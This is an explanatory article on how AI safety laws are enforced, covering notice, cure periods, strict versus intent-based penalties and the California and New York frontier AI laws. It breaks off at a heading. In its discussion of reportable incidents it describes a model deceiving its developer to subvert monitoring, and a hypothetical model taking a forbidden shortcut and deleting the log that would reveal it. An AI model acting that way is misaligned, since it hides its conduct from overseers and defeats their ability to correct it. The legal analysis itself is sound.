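# Enforcing AI safety duties without proof of intent: notice, cure periods and strict penalties

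## What are notice, cure periods and strict penalties?

Notice, cure periods and strict penalties are tools for enforcing regulations against companies. Notice is a written statement from a public authority to a suspected violator that names the alleged breach. The law may require it before the authority can seek a penalty. A cure period is a fixed time after notice in which the violator can correct the breach to avoid or reduce the penalty. A strict penalty is a civil penalty for the breach itself, and requires no proof that the violator intended it, knew of it or was careless. An intent-based penalty requires proof of a state of mind, such as purpose or knowledge. A legislature can combine these freely, and a strict penalty with a generous cure period may be more lenient than an intent-based penalty with none.

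Environmental and food and drug regulators have used these tools for decades. They matter for AI because some American states now put safety duties on the companies that train the largest models. California's governor signed one such law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), on 29 September 2025, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's briefing *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

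A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models using more computation than a legal threshold. California's threshold is 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning, according to the text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation. A "large" frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including its affiliates' revenue.

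A frontier AI framework is a developer's written account of how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. In California, catastrophic risk is roughly the risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large frontier developers must publish their frameworks and comply with them, so a company can break the law by failing to follow its own framework.

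A critical safety incident is an event, defined by statute, that a frontier developer must report to the government by a deadline, which in California is 15 days after discovery. Theft of a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) counts if it leads to death or injury. A model's use of deception to get around its developer's monitoring also counts if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This kind of deception can happen entirely inside the company.

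### The ladder of mental states

Fault means a blameworthy state of mind or conduct. American lawyers usually divide it into the four grades of the *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute drafted as a template for state legislatures. *Stated Culpability Requirements* (England, 2022) reviews the law of twenty-five states whose culpability provisions show the Code's influence. The Code's drafters wanted to get rid of words like "maliciously", which had no fixed meaning (Open Casebook, *MPC culpability definitions*). The Code covers crimes, but civil penalty laws use much of the same vocabulary.

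Suppose a developer's framework promises a security test before every internal launch, and one model launches without it. The manager in charge acted purposely if his aim was to skip the test, perhaps because he wanted to keep a launch date. To prove that, an enforcer needs evidence of his aim, such as an instruction or a plan. The manager acted knowingly if he was aware that the test had not been run and let the launch go ahead, whether or not he wanted the test skipped. To prove that, the enforcer must show what he knew when he allowed the launch, usually from emails, chat logs or testimony.

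Recklessness is the conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk. The manager was reckless if he had read that tests were often failing to run and launched without checking, so the enforcer has to prove that the warning reached him and that he launched anyway. Negligence doesn't require proof of what he was thinking. The manager was negligent if he should have been aware of the risk, which the enforcer can prove by using industry practice and expert witnesses to show what a reasonable developer would have done. The Code requires a "gross deviation" from reasonable care, which is more than ordinary civil negligence. If liability has no mental element, the enforcer has to prove only the launch date and the absence of a test result.

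Proof of a higher grade always satisfies a lower requirement, so proof of purpose is enough where the statute requires knowledge. The Code also treats awareness of a high probability that a fact exists as knowledge of it, unless the person actually believes that it does not exist. Ignorance of the law itself is normally no defense. Similarly, *Basic Information on Enforcement*, from the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), describes "knowing violations" as those in which the person or company was aware of the facts that create the violation, as when a company decides not to install a required pollution control device.

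What an enforcer must prove is separate from how strong the proof must be. EPA explains that a civil case requires a preponderance of the evidence, meaning a better than 50 percent chance that the claim is true, while a criminal case requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. A civil penalty that depends on intent therefore requires proof of knowledge, but only to the lower standard.

All the grades describe people's states of mind, so they are hard to apply when an AI system acts on its own. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, point out that regulation assumes a company knows and can control the risks of its activity, and that autonomous systems weaken both assumptions. If a model does something that no employee foresaw, an enforcer who must prove knowledge cannot do so until someone at the company learns what happened.

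### Strict penalties, strict tort liability and absolute liability

People most often associate "strict liability" with tort law, which covers civil wrongs for which a victim can sue. Under strict tort liability, the victim doesn't have to prove carelessness but must still show that the defendant caused them harm, and the compensation matches the loss. A strict civil penalty is paid to the state and requires no victim, and its size depends on the statute and the seriousness of the breach. A late safety report that hurts nobody can therefore lead to a strict penalty but not to damages.

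EPA uses both penalties for violations and liability for harm. It sets civil penalties to recover what a violator saved by not complying and to reflect the gravity of the violation. Liability for cleaning up contaminated sites is tied to harm, and EPA says a defendant who can show that the harm is divisible is "liable only for the harm it caused".

Under absolute liability, a defendant who committed the forbidden act is guilty even if blameless. The clearest account is the Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Sault Ste. Marie (City)* (1978), which distinguished absolute liability from "strict liability" and from offences where the prosecution must prove a guilty mind. Under strict liability in this Canadian sense, the prosecution must prove the forbidden act beyond reasonable doubt, but the defendant can escape conviction by proving, on the balance of probabilities, that it took all reasonable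 care or reasonably believed in a mistaken set of facts. Lawyers call this the due-diligence defence, and absolute liability does not allow it. In the case itself, a contractor hired to dispose of the city's refuse had polluted a creek, and prosecutors charged both the contractor and the city. The court put pollution under strict liability and ordered a new trial to determine whether the city had been at fault.

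American usage is looser. EPA calls its civil liability "strict" and says it arises simply from the existence of a violation, even one that began with an accident or mistake. In Canada, that would sound like absolute liability. The phrase also appears in proposals for new crimes. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) calls for strict liability offences for AI developers who cause public harm, alongside intent-based offences for people who knowingly bypass a model's guardrails. A reader who sees "strict liability" in an AI bill has to check who receives the money and whether proof of due care is a defence, because a strict penalty may allow or exclude that defence.

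### Warnings, preconditions and orders

Notice can be a plain warning. The U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sends warning letters to companies whose products break its rules, and FDA's *Regulatory Procedures Manual* (2024) describes them as a chance for voluntary correction before enforcement. An older edition of the manual states that FDA has no legal duty to warn anyone first, outside a few areas such as radiation from electronic products, and that a letter is "informal and advisory". Warning letters are also used to establish "prior notice", so a company that carries on after receiving one will struggle to claim that it did not know.

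Notice can also be a legal precondition for suing, so that a court must dismiss a case brought without it. In *Olaf A. Hallstrom et ux. v. Tillamook County* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court applied this rule to dairy farmers who believed that a neighboring county landfill violated federal waste law. That law lets citizens sue, but only 60 days after they have notified the alleged violator, the state and EPA. The farmers wrote to the landfill's operator but did not notify the state or EPA. They sued a year later, and the trial court found that the landfill had violated the law. After nearly four years of litigation, the Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed because the wait is mandatory and a judge cannot waive it. The opinion lists sixteen other federal statutes with similar notice clauses, and the Ninth Circuit (2025), a federal appeals court, has since applied the one in the Clean Water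 Act. These clauses bind private citizens, but a legislature can put the same condition on a public enforcer.

An order to correct is the most forceful form of notice. EPA can issue one under its own authority, with or without a penalty, directing a company to comply. Failure to comply with an order is itself grounds for a lawsuit, while a company that ignores a warning letter faces only the original allegation.

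### What a cure period can do

Under the most generous cure period, the enforcer cannot sue if the violator corrects the breach in time. Citizen suits under the Clean Water Act work roughly like this. The U.S. Supreme Court held in 1987 that citizens cannot sue over wholly past violations, partly because notice is meant to let the violator comply fully and make the suit unnecessary. EPA, however, can still recover civil penalties for such violations under a different section of the act, according to the summary in Environmental Law Reporter's *Gwaltney of Smithfield, Ltd. v. Chesapeake Bay Foundation*.

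Other cure periods only lower the penalty, by a fixed share or at the court's discretion. The weakest kind applies to continuing violations, where a breach lasts over time and the enforcer may claim a penalty for each day. Prompt correction prevents new daily penalties, but the violator still owes for the days before notice.

The farmers in the landfill case pointed out that a violator can do further damage during the 60 days, or finish what the citizen was trying to stop. The Supreme Court accepted this danger but replied that Congress had struck the balance, with exceptions such as the one for toxic pollutants, which lets citizens sue at once. A breach is incurable if later compliance cannot undo the harm or restore the lost information. The 2012 edition of FDA's *Regulatory Procedures Manual* rules out warning letters for false statements to the government for much the same reason, describing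 them as willful acts that "cannot be retracted".

A cure period that starts with notice also depends on the enforcer learning of the breach. The detection probability is the chance that this happens within a given period. The enforcer can learn of a breach through a self-report, in which the violator discloses it before the enforcer discovers it.

### A report filed 40 days late

Suppose a law gives a frontier developer 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident and sets a flat penalty of $1 million for a late report. A developer's safety team discovers an incident on 1 March, so the report is due on 16 March. An employee tips off the state's attorney general, who sends the developer notice on 26 March. The developer files the report on 25 April, 40 days late. If the law allowed a 60-day cure period from notice, that period would run until 25 May.

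Two versions of the facts matter. In one, executives knew the report was due and held it back until after a product launch. In the other, the employee who drafted it left the company and everyone believed it had been sent.

| Design | What the attorney general must prove | What the developer can prove in answer | Pays if executives held the report | Pays if staff believed it sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
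| Strict, no cure | Dates of discovery and filing | Nothing that helps, unless the law allows a due-diligence defence | $1 million | $1 million |
| Strict, 60-day cure | The dates, and that notice went out | That it filed by 25 May | $0 | $0 |
| Intent-based, no cure | The dates, and that those responsible knew the report had not gone | Nothing required; it can contest the evidence of knowledge | $1 million | $0 |
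| Intent-based, 60-day cure | The dates, the knowledge and the notice | That it filed by 25 May | $0 | $0 |

Under the intent-based designs, the case depends on internal records. An executive's message saying "after the launch" would probably be enough. A harder case is a manager who noticed that the state had sent no acknowledgement and chose not to ask why. Under the *Model Penal Code*, he counts as knowing that the report had never gone out if he was aware of a high probability that it hadn't and did not actually believe otherwise. If the law allows a due-diligence defence, a developer whose staff believed the report had been sent could escape even a strict penalty. It would have to prove that it had a sensible system for checking such filings, and 40 days without an acknowledgement would count against it.

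Even the strict designs depend in one respect on what the developer knew, because the 15 days run from when it discovered the incident. If the developer persuades the court that it discovered the incident only on 10 April, its 25 April report was on time and there is no breach under any of the four designs.

The zeros in the table apply to a cure period that bars the action. If the cure period only halved the penalty, the developer would still owe $500,000 under the strict design. If the law instead charged $25,000 a day and the cure period only stopped the daily penalty from accruing, the developer would owe $250,000 for the 10 days before notice and nothing for the 30 days after it.

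Without the employee's tip, the attorney general would have learned of the breach from the late report and sent notice after 25 April, when the developer had nothing left to file. The developer would argue that it had already cured the breach. The attorney general would reply that the breach was incurable, because the state had gone 40 days without information it was entitled to and no later filing could change that. If the statute exempts incurable breaches from the cure period and the court agrees with the attorney general, the developer owes $1 million under the strict design, whichever version of the facts is true. Under the intent-based design, it owes that amount only if its executives held the report back.

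## Why do some laws require proof of intent and others not?

Courts in the United States and Canada normally require proof of a guilty mind to convict someone of a crime, but they have long made exceptions for laws that regulate business to protect public safety. The US Supreme Court explained both the rule and the exceptions in *Morissette v. United States* (1952). Morissette, a scrap collector, took three tons of rusting bomb casings from an Air Force practice range in broad daylight and sold them for $84. He told investigators that he had thought they were abandoned, but the trial judge refused to let the jury consider that belief, and the jury convicted him of stealing government property. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction because theft had always required intent and Congress had given no sign of wanting to change that. According to Johnson (2013), American lawyers usually trace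 the presumption that a crime requires a mental state to this opinion.

The exceptions are called public welfare offences. According to the Supreme Court, they multiplied as industrial machinery, fast traffic, crowded cities and mass-produced food and drugs created new dangers. A Connecticut court held in 1849 that a tavernkeeper who sold liquor to a habitual drunkard was guilty even if he did not know the buyer's habits. Massachusetts courts applied the same rule to sellers of adulterated milk in the 1860s. These were criminal cases, but the judges' reasoning applies at least as well to civil penalties.

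### The harm does not depend on intent

The simplest reason for dropping intent is that "whatever the intent of the violator, the injury is the same", as the US Supreme Court put it. Adulterated milk makes people just as ill when the seller does not know it is adulterated. Many violations of laws that don't require intent injure nobody directly and only create a danger that the law is meant to reduce. Likewise, if a developer launches a model without a promised security test, the model is equally exposed to theft whether the manager skipped the test on purpose or believed it had been run.

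This argument alone would also apply to crimes that require proof of intent. The government lost the same casings whether or not Morissette meant to steal them, yet the Court required proof that he did. Identical harm is a good reason to stop the conduct, but an order to correct it can do that without punishing anyone. To justify punishment, the Court added that the accused can usually prevent the violation with reasonable care, that the penalties are usually small and that a conviction does no grave damage to the offender's reputation. Benjamin Cardozo, then a New York judge, had been similarly cautious in 1918, upholding "moderate" fines for unintended breaches of a labor law but leaving open whether the state could imprison people for them.

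The Supreme Court of Canada was not persuaded that light penalties make it fair to convict a blameless defendant, who still loses time, pays lawyers and suffers the disgrace of a conviction. Penalties had also risen. Fines for breaking health and safety rules had once been $20 or $25, but the pollution law in the *Sault Ste. Marie* case allowed $5,000 for a first offence and, for later ones, $10,000 and up to a year in prison.

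A civil penalty carries no conviction or prison term, which removes much of the stigma but none of the legal costs. President Trump's executive order of 9 May 2025, *Fighting Overcriminalization in Federal Regulations*, relies on the same distinction. Under the order, strict liability offences are "generally disfavored", and federal agencies that want to enforce one should consider civil rather than criminal proceedings. The order is therefore a poor basis for objecting to strict civil penalties, and it does not bind the states that have passed AI laws. The size of a civil penalty still matters, because $1 million would ruin a small company but is only 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a developer at California's $500 million threshold.

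### The company controls the risk and the evidence

The argument from control is clearest in the US Supreme Court's *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943). Dotterweich was president of a company that bought drugs from manufacturers, repacked them under its own label and shipped them to other states. Some of the drugs were adulterated or mislabelled. A jury convicted him, although prosecutors did not claim he knew about the shipments, and the Supreme Court upheld the verdict. The Court reasoned that Congress had put the risk of a bad shipment on people with "at least the opportunity of informing themselves" because the public was "wholly helpless".

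Justice Murphy replied in dissent that guilt is personal, and that Dotterweich had neither taken part in the shipments nor known of them. This is the strongest objection to strict penalties, and its force depends on whether the defendant could have prevented the breach. Congress had let drug dealers protect themselves from prosecution for a shipment by obtaining, in good faith, the supplier's signed guaranty that the goods were sound.

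In *United States v. Park* (1975), the US Supreme Court applied the argument to a much larger company. Park was the president of Acme Markets, a food chain with about 36,000 employees, 874 stores and 16 warehouses. FDA inspectors found rodents in the Baltimore warehouse in 1971 and again four months later. Park testified that he had assigned sanitation to "dependable subordinates". The Court upheld his conviction, for which he was fined $50 on each of five counts. It held that people who run food companies owe the public "the highest standard of foresight and vigilance", but that the law does not demand what is "objectively impossible". If an executive produces some evidence that he was powerless to prevent a violation, the government must therefore prove beyond reasonable doubt that he had the power to prevent it. The Court observed that even if nobody could fully control daily conditions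 in 874 stores, an executive could keep 16 warehouses clean.

AI weakens the argument from control in some settings. Reed and colleagues point out that knowledge is divided along the chain of companies that build, adapt and use a model. The original developer knows the model's limitations but not how others will use it, and a bank that uses the model may never hear about those limitations. This division largely disappears when a frontier developer uses its own model inside the company, because the same company trained the model, chose its safeguards and deployed it. But the model may still behave unpredictably, so a strict penalty for what it does is harder to defend than one for missing a reporting deadline or skipping a promised test, which the developer's staff can control however the model behaves.

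Another argument for not requiring proof of intent is that the accused controls the evidence of it. The Supreme Court of Canada accepted that prosecutors in regulatory cases can almost never prove wrongful intent. It quoted the English judge Lord Diplock, who said that the accused "alone can know on what belief he acted". A regulator can check its own files to see when a report arrived, but it can learn why the report was late only from the company's messages and staff.

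In *Morissette*, the US Supreme Court was wary of the argument that intent requirements should be dropped because intent is hard to prove. It warned that the "obvious effect" of dropping them is to make conviction easier, and that requiring intent would obstruct the purpose of any statute if one assumes the purpose was to convict without it. Difficulty of proof is a better argument when the defendant holds nearly all the evidence, as a developer does when a breach happens on its own computers. Even then, the law could require the defendant to explain itself and take the explanation into account.

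### Knowledge in a large company is scattered

Sometimes nobody at a company has a guilty mind, so even full access to its files would not prove intent. Suppose an engineer knows that a security test crashed, a product manager knows that the model went live that evening, and a compliance officer knows that the company promised in its framework to complete the test before every launch. Each knows only one of these facts, so nobody knows that the company is in breach. Business ethicists call this the "many hands" problem. Krook argues that groups of AI agents create it too, because the outcome depends on several sets of instructions and on how the agents interact.

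Some American courts have dealt with this by treating a company as knowing everything that its employees know between them. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), the trial judge gave the jury that instruction, and a federal appeals court upheld the bank's conviction for failing to report a customer's large cash withdrawals. Under this doctrine of collective knowledge, the developer in the example knew about its breach. Other courts have refused to go that far. In 2010, the federal appeals court in Washington rejected the doctrine in a civil case against the government contractor SAIC, under a law that penalises knowingly false claims for public money. It objected that plaintiffs could establish a guilty state of mind by combining pieces of innocent knowledge held by people who had never spoken to each other.

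A legislature that wants to penalise the developer in the example therefore can't rely on the word "knowingly". If courts accept collective knowledge, the intent-based penalty becomes almost strict, since someone in a large company usually knows each of the relevant facts. If courts reject it, the company escapes the penalty because its staff didn't share what they knew. Either a strict penalty or a negligence standard avoids this problem. The developer would be negligent because a reasonable developer would have made sure that a crashed test stopped the launch.

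### A defence for companies that took reasonable care

Supporters of absolute liability argue that companies will take extra precautions if they know that ignorance and mistakes will not excuse them. The Supreme Court of Canada answered that nobody had shown this. It doubted that a company already taking every reasonable precaution would do more when no amount of care could serve as a defence. It also worried that convicting careful people would make them cynical about the law.

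The opposite worry is that strict penalties will make companies too cautious. A developer that expects to be fined for every mistake might delay harmless releases or report every odd output as an incident, which would overwhelm the regulator. The due-diligence defence addresses this worry, because a company that can show it took all reasonable care pays no penalty and so has little reason to do more. The defence also answers most of the objection that strict penalties are unfair to blameless companies.

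The Canadian court made this middle category the default for public welfare offences, and reserved absolute liability for cases where the legislature has clearly chosen it. An Ontario speeding case that the court discussed shows the difference. The driver had relied on his speedometer, which a police test at the scene showed was broken. One court set aside his conviction because he had reasonably believed he was within the limit. A higher court restored it because it considered speeding an absolute liability offence, for which a reasonable mistake was no excuse.

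The company must prove that it took care, so a lack of records hurts the company rather than the prosecutor. The court also rejected the objection that hearing such evidence takes too long, because judges already hear it at sentencing. *Park* reaches a similar result in a different way. Justice Stewart described the majority's standard as "the language of negligence" and agreed with it, though he dissented because he thought the trial judge had given the jury too little guidance. However, the US Supreme Court left the final burden of proof on the government, and the excuse it described was that the executive was powerless, which is harder to establish than reasonable care.

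The due diligence defence makes rulings less predictable. *Due Diligence in Environmental Offences* reports that Canadian appeal courts have often overturned lower courts for applying it wrongly. Judges would probably find it even harder to apply to frontier AI, because there is less established practice to compare a developer's conduct with. The EU also requires some fault, since it fines providers of general-purpose AI models only for intentional or negligent breaches.

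### Unclear duties

A fault requirement may also protect companies from duties they cannot be sure of meeting. The food and drug law in *Dotterweich* did not mention corporate officers, and Justice Murphy thought everyone was entitled to "an unequivocal warning from the legislature" before facing punishment. Frontier developers have a similar problem when they must decide whether a model's deception shows a "materially" higher catastrophic risk.

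Requiring proof of knowledge protects developers less than it might seem to, because ignorance of the law is normally no defense. A developer can know exactly how its model behaved, wrongly conclude that the behavior was not a reportable incident, and still have all the knowledge the law requires. A clearer definition of a reportable incident would protect it better, as would a rule that the violator must have known its conduct was unlawful.

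A legislature can also set different mental states for different duties in the same law. In the US Supreme Court's *Aaron v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (1980), Peter Aaron supervised salesmen at a brokerage firm. Two of them told investors that a lawn-care company was about to start selling a small car, which was untrue. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, asked for a court order against Aaron under several provisions, including three neighboring clauses of the Securities Act of 1933:

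| What the clause forbids | Must the SEC prove intent to deceive? | The Court's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Using a "device, scheme, or artifice to defraud" | Yes | The words describe knowing or intentional misconduct |
| Obtaining money through an untrue statement or omission about an important fact | No | Nothing in the words suggests a state of mind |
| Conduct that "operates or would operate as a fraud" on the buyer | No | The words concern the effect on investors |

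The same approach would suit an AI law. A clause that requires a report within 15 days could carry a strict penalty, because anyone can check whether the report was filed on time. Scheming to mislead the regulator involves a purpose, so a clause against it makes little sense without proof of intent. In *Aaron*, the US Supreme Court drew this kind of distinction from the wording of each clause, so if a legislature doesn't specify a mental state, courts will have to infer it from the words the legislature chose.

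### How notice can prove knowledge

The SEC won its case against Aaron anyway. When the case returned to the Second Circuit, the court upheld the order in *Securities And Exchange Commission v. Peter E. Aaron* because the trial judge had found that Aaron acted with intent. The evidence included two phone calls from the lawn-care company's lawyer, who told Aaron what the salesmen were saying and that it was false, so Aaron could not claim ignorance. He promised that the false statements would stop, but he only told one of the salesmen about the complaint and asked him to contact the lawyer.

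A regulator's written warning can also be evidence that a defendant was on notice of a problem. In *Park*, prosecutors showed the jury a letter that the FDA had sent to Park in April 1970 about rodents in Acme's Philadelphia warehouse, more than a year before inspectors found the problem in Baltimore. Largely the same people were responsible for sanitation in both places. The US Supreme Court allowed the letter as evidence because it showed that Park was on notice that he could not rely on his subordinates. Knowledge was not an element of the offence, but the letter undermined his claim that he had been right to trust them.

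The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, uses notice to prove knowledge routinely. The FTC Act allows it to seek civil penalties from a company for a practice that it has already condemned in a case against someone else, but only if the company had "actual knowledge" that the practice was unfair or deceptive and unlawful. The procedure works as follows:

1. The FTC brings an administrative case against one company and issues a final order that finds the practice unfair or deceptive. A settlement does not count.
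2. It sends other companies a "notice of penalty offenses", which describes the condemned practices and the decisions against them.
3. If a company that received the notice later engages in one of those practices, the FTC can sue it in federal court and use the notice as evidence that it knew the practice was unlawful.
4. The company can still dispute the facts and ask the court to review the FTC's earlier conclusion about the law.

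This differs from the notice that starts a cure period because it goes out before any breach and does not accuse the recipient of anything. It also gives the recipient the clear warning that Justice Murphy wanted.

The FTC's notices prove that a company knew the law, while the letter to Park helped prove that he knew his system was failing. An enforcer of an AI law may need to prove knowledge of the law or of the facts. If an attorney general wrote to every frontier developer to explain the 15-day reporting deadline, the letter would show that they all knew about the duty, but not that anyone at a particular developer knew a particular report had never been sent. A letter about an earlier missed report would come closer to showing that, because the managers who read it would know that their filing system could not be trusted.

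An enforcer's notice cannot prove what a company knew before the notice arrived, so it is useless as evidence of intent for a breach that had ended before the enforcer sent it. If the breach continues or happens again, the notice can establish that the company knew from the day it arrived.

### Why strict duties soften in practice

A duty that does not mention fault may still end up depending on it. Reed and colleagues studied duties to achieve a result, such as the fair processing of personal data under European law. In theory, the reason for failing such a duty does not matter, and regulators have insisted on this when companies or public bodies blamed an algorithm. For example, the Dutch tax authority used an automated scoring system that wrongly marked thousands of benefit applicants from minorities as suspected fraudsters. The tax authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate,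 but the Dutch data protection authority rejected that defence because the tax authority had chosen to use the system.

But regulators are often more lenient when a company breaches such a duty despite its efforts. Reed and colleagues describe how this happens. The regulator publishes guidance on how to comply, and its enforcement policy states or implies that a company that followed the guidance will only have to fix the problem for the future. Following the guidance mostly means setting up systems for managing risk. No such system can prevent every failure, so the regulator finds it hard to justify a severe penalty for an isolated one. As a result, the company has to meet a standard of "due diligence", which Reed and colleagues place somewhat above reasonable care but well short of an absolute duty.

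This argument about how regulators behave rests mainly on their published policies rather than on a count of the penalties they imposed. Microsoft funded the research, and companies like it would benefit from the softer standard. The policies also allow harsh enforcement. The British data protection regulator, for example, promises to take self-reports and good record-keeping into account, but reserves the right to use its strongest powers immediately in serious cases.

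Still, the argument fits frontier AI frameworks well, because a framework is itself a system for managing risk. A developer that ran its promised security test before 99 launches but missed it before the hundredth would ask for leniency on these grounds. A regulator that had published guidance and approved of the developer's system would probably be more receptive than an attorney general suing for a penalty fixed by statute.

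## What must be proved under the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois?

In California and New York, an attorney general who sues a frontier developer usually has to prove only that the developer failed to do something the law requires, not that anyone at the company intended the failure or knew about it. The main exception is for false statements, because a developer owes no penalty for one it made reasonably and in good faith. Illinois passed a law in 2026 that closely resembles the other two, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

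### The penalty clauses

The penalty clause in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies only to large frontier developers and covers four failures, which the table below lists. The penalty depends on "the severity of the violation" and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can sue for it. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* reproduces the clause from the state's code.

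New York's law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, covers the same four failures in almost the same words. The New York State Senate's *Section 1427 Violations* (2026) sets a maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The attorney general brings the case, and private citizens have no right to sue under the act. A developer may still argue that another person or cause was responsible for any alleged harm. That doesn't defeat a penalty that requires no harm, but a court might then consider the violation less severe.

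Illinois also sets maximum penalties of $1 million and $3 million, and only the attorney general can enforce the law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

| Failure (California and New York) | What the attorney general must prove | Where fault can matter |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or inadequate document | The document was due and the developer did not publish or send a compliant one | Only in the size of the penalty |
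| False statement | The statement was false or misleading on an important point | The developer escapes if it made the statement reasonably and in good faith |
| Unreported incident | The event meets the legal definition and the developer missed the deadline | The deadline depends on what the developer had learned |
| Breach of its own framework | The framework contained a promise and the developer did not keep it | Only if the promise itself was to take reasonable care, or in the size of the penalty |

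Neither state's clause contains words such as "knowingly" or "willfully". A developer's lawyers could still ask a court to read a mental state into the clause, but there are several arguments against doing so. "Fails to report" describes a result, and in *Aaron* the US Supreme Court required no proof of intent where a clause described an effect on investors. That decision doesn't bind California's courts when they interpret a state law, but they may find its reasoning persuasive. The California Legislature also wrote a good-faith exception only for false statements, which suggests it did not want good faith to excuse the other three failures. Courts must also construe SB 53 "liberally" to achieve its purposes.

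Smaller frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents, but the penalty clauses don't cover them, so a smaller developer that conceals an incident breaks the law without risking this penalty. The clauses also set penalties per violation rather than per day, and they don't define a violation. If a developer breaks the same promise before ten launches, the attorney general can argue for ten violations. A report filed a year late looks like one violation, the same as a report filed a day late, so a developer that has missed the deadline has little reason to hurry unless the court treats a longer delay as more severe.

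Neither California's nor New York's penalty clause contains a cure period. A separate rule in the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers developers that operate without a required disclosure statement, submit false information in one or fail to pay their share of the regulator's costs. The state's AI office can act against them only after notice and a hearing. The hearing lets a developer dispute the allegation but doesn't entitle it to avoid punishment by correcting the problem.

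Illinois probably has no cure period either. Davis Wright Tremaine lists the Illinois law's most notable differences from the California and New York laws as mandatory independent audits, stronger internal whistleblower reporting and a ban on local AI regulation. A cure period would also be a notable difference, so its absence from the list is some evidence that Illinois doesn't have one.

### When good faith is a defence

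California prohibits developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead the public about whether they follow their frameworks. The prohibition doesn't apply to a statement made in good faith that was "reasonable under the circumstances". New York's code, as published by the State Senate, contains an identical exception.

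To avoid a penalty for a false statement, a developer must have made it both in good faith and reasonably. Suppose a developer announces that it completed every promised security test before a launch, although one test had crashed. If the employee who wrote the announcement relied on a normally accurate dashboard that showed the test as complete, the developer would probably escape a penalty. If she sincerely believed the claim but never checked it, she acted in good faith but probably not reasonably, and the developer could owe up to $1 million. The standard is therefore close to negligence, since it excuses mistakes made despite reasonable care but not careless mistakes or lies.

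The exception covers only the announcement. The launch without a completed test also breached the developer's framework, and good faith is no defence to that breach.

California's law doesn't specify who has to prove good faith under the exception. A court could put the burden on the developer, because it is relying on the exception and holds the evidence, or could require the attorney general to disprove good faith. It may also be unclear whose good faith matters. If the employee who wrote the announcement was honest and careful but an engineer knew that the test had crashed, a court would have to decide whether to attribute the engineer's knowledge to the company.

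When New York's legislature repealed an earlier version of the RAISE Act and replaced it with the current one, it made false-statement violations easier to prove and lowered the penalties. The earlier version banned only "knowingly" false or misleading statements, according to National Law Review. The developer would have owed no penalty for the employee who never checked her claim, because the attorney general could not have proved that she knew it was false. Its maximum penalties were $10 million for a first violation of the transparency requirements and $30 million for later ones.

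Fault also affects how much a developer pays. Neither state defines "severity", and a court could easily decide that hiding an incident on purpose is more severe than forgetting to report it. An attorney general can win without evidence of what executives knew, but would want that evidence when asking for the full $1 million.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

Although the penalty for an unreported incident is strict, the attorney general first has to prove that the event was a critical safety incident, which can be difficult. California and New York use the same definition, which covers four kinds of event:

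1. unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, tampering with them or copying them out of the company ("exfiltration"), if someone dies or is injured as a result
2. harm from the "materialization" of a catastrophic risk, meaning that the feared event happens
3. a developer's loss of control over a frontier model, if that kills or injures someone
4. a model's use of "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, under further conditions.

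Everything on this list except deception requires actual harm. If a foreign government steals a model's weights and nobody gets hurt, the developer has no duty to report the theft as a critical safety incident. The developer also has no such duty if a model escapes its control for a week without injuring anyone, unless the model also used deception that meets the legal conditions.

A catastrophic risk must be "foreseeable and material", as well as large enough to meet the threshold for casualties or damage. It must also involve a model doing one of three things:

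- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The word "foreseeable" brings back part of a negligence standard. Suppose an out-of-control model causes $2 billion in damage, twice the threshold, but injures nobody. The attorney general would have to show that this kind of risk was foreseeable. If the developer convinced the court that it wasn't, the event would not be a critical safety incident unless deception was involved.

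Deception is the most important category for breaches inside a company because it requires no victim. The attorney general would mainly have to prove that the model used deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, and that it did so in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". The deception must also have occurred outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", so deception in tests meant to provoke it doesn't count.

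The last condition is the hardest to prove. Suppose a developer asks its model to speed up a program, and the model takes a forbidden shortcut and deletes the log that would have revealed it. The model has interfered with monitoring, but the attorney general would also need to show that the episode indicated a materially higher risk of a catastrophe. The developer's experts would reply that cheating on a coding task indicates no such risk. The developer also holds the model, the logs and the results of any similar tests. Under a strict penalty, the state doesn't have to prove what the company's staff were thinking, but it still has to prove that the model's behavior indicated the higher risk.

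Earlier drafts of SB 53 would have made this easier. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for a hearing on 16 July, describes a version that treated any unauthorized access to model weights as an incident, along with any deception outside a test designed to provoke it. Loss of control counted even if it damaged only property. The committee also proposed counting the first time a model reached a dangerous capability threshold in its developer's own safety plan. A developer could have checked most of these against its records without predicting a catastrophe.

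The bill had dropped that last category and given the others their present limits by the time the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote its second analysis, for a hearing on 11 September. The committee listed the narrower incident definitions among several changes meant to address opponents' concerns. New York narrowed its definition too. National Law Review reported that the earlier version of the RAISE Act also covered the escape or theft of model weights, critical failures of technical or administrative controls, and unauthorized use of a model.

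### How California dropped penalties graded by knowledge

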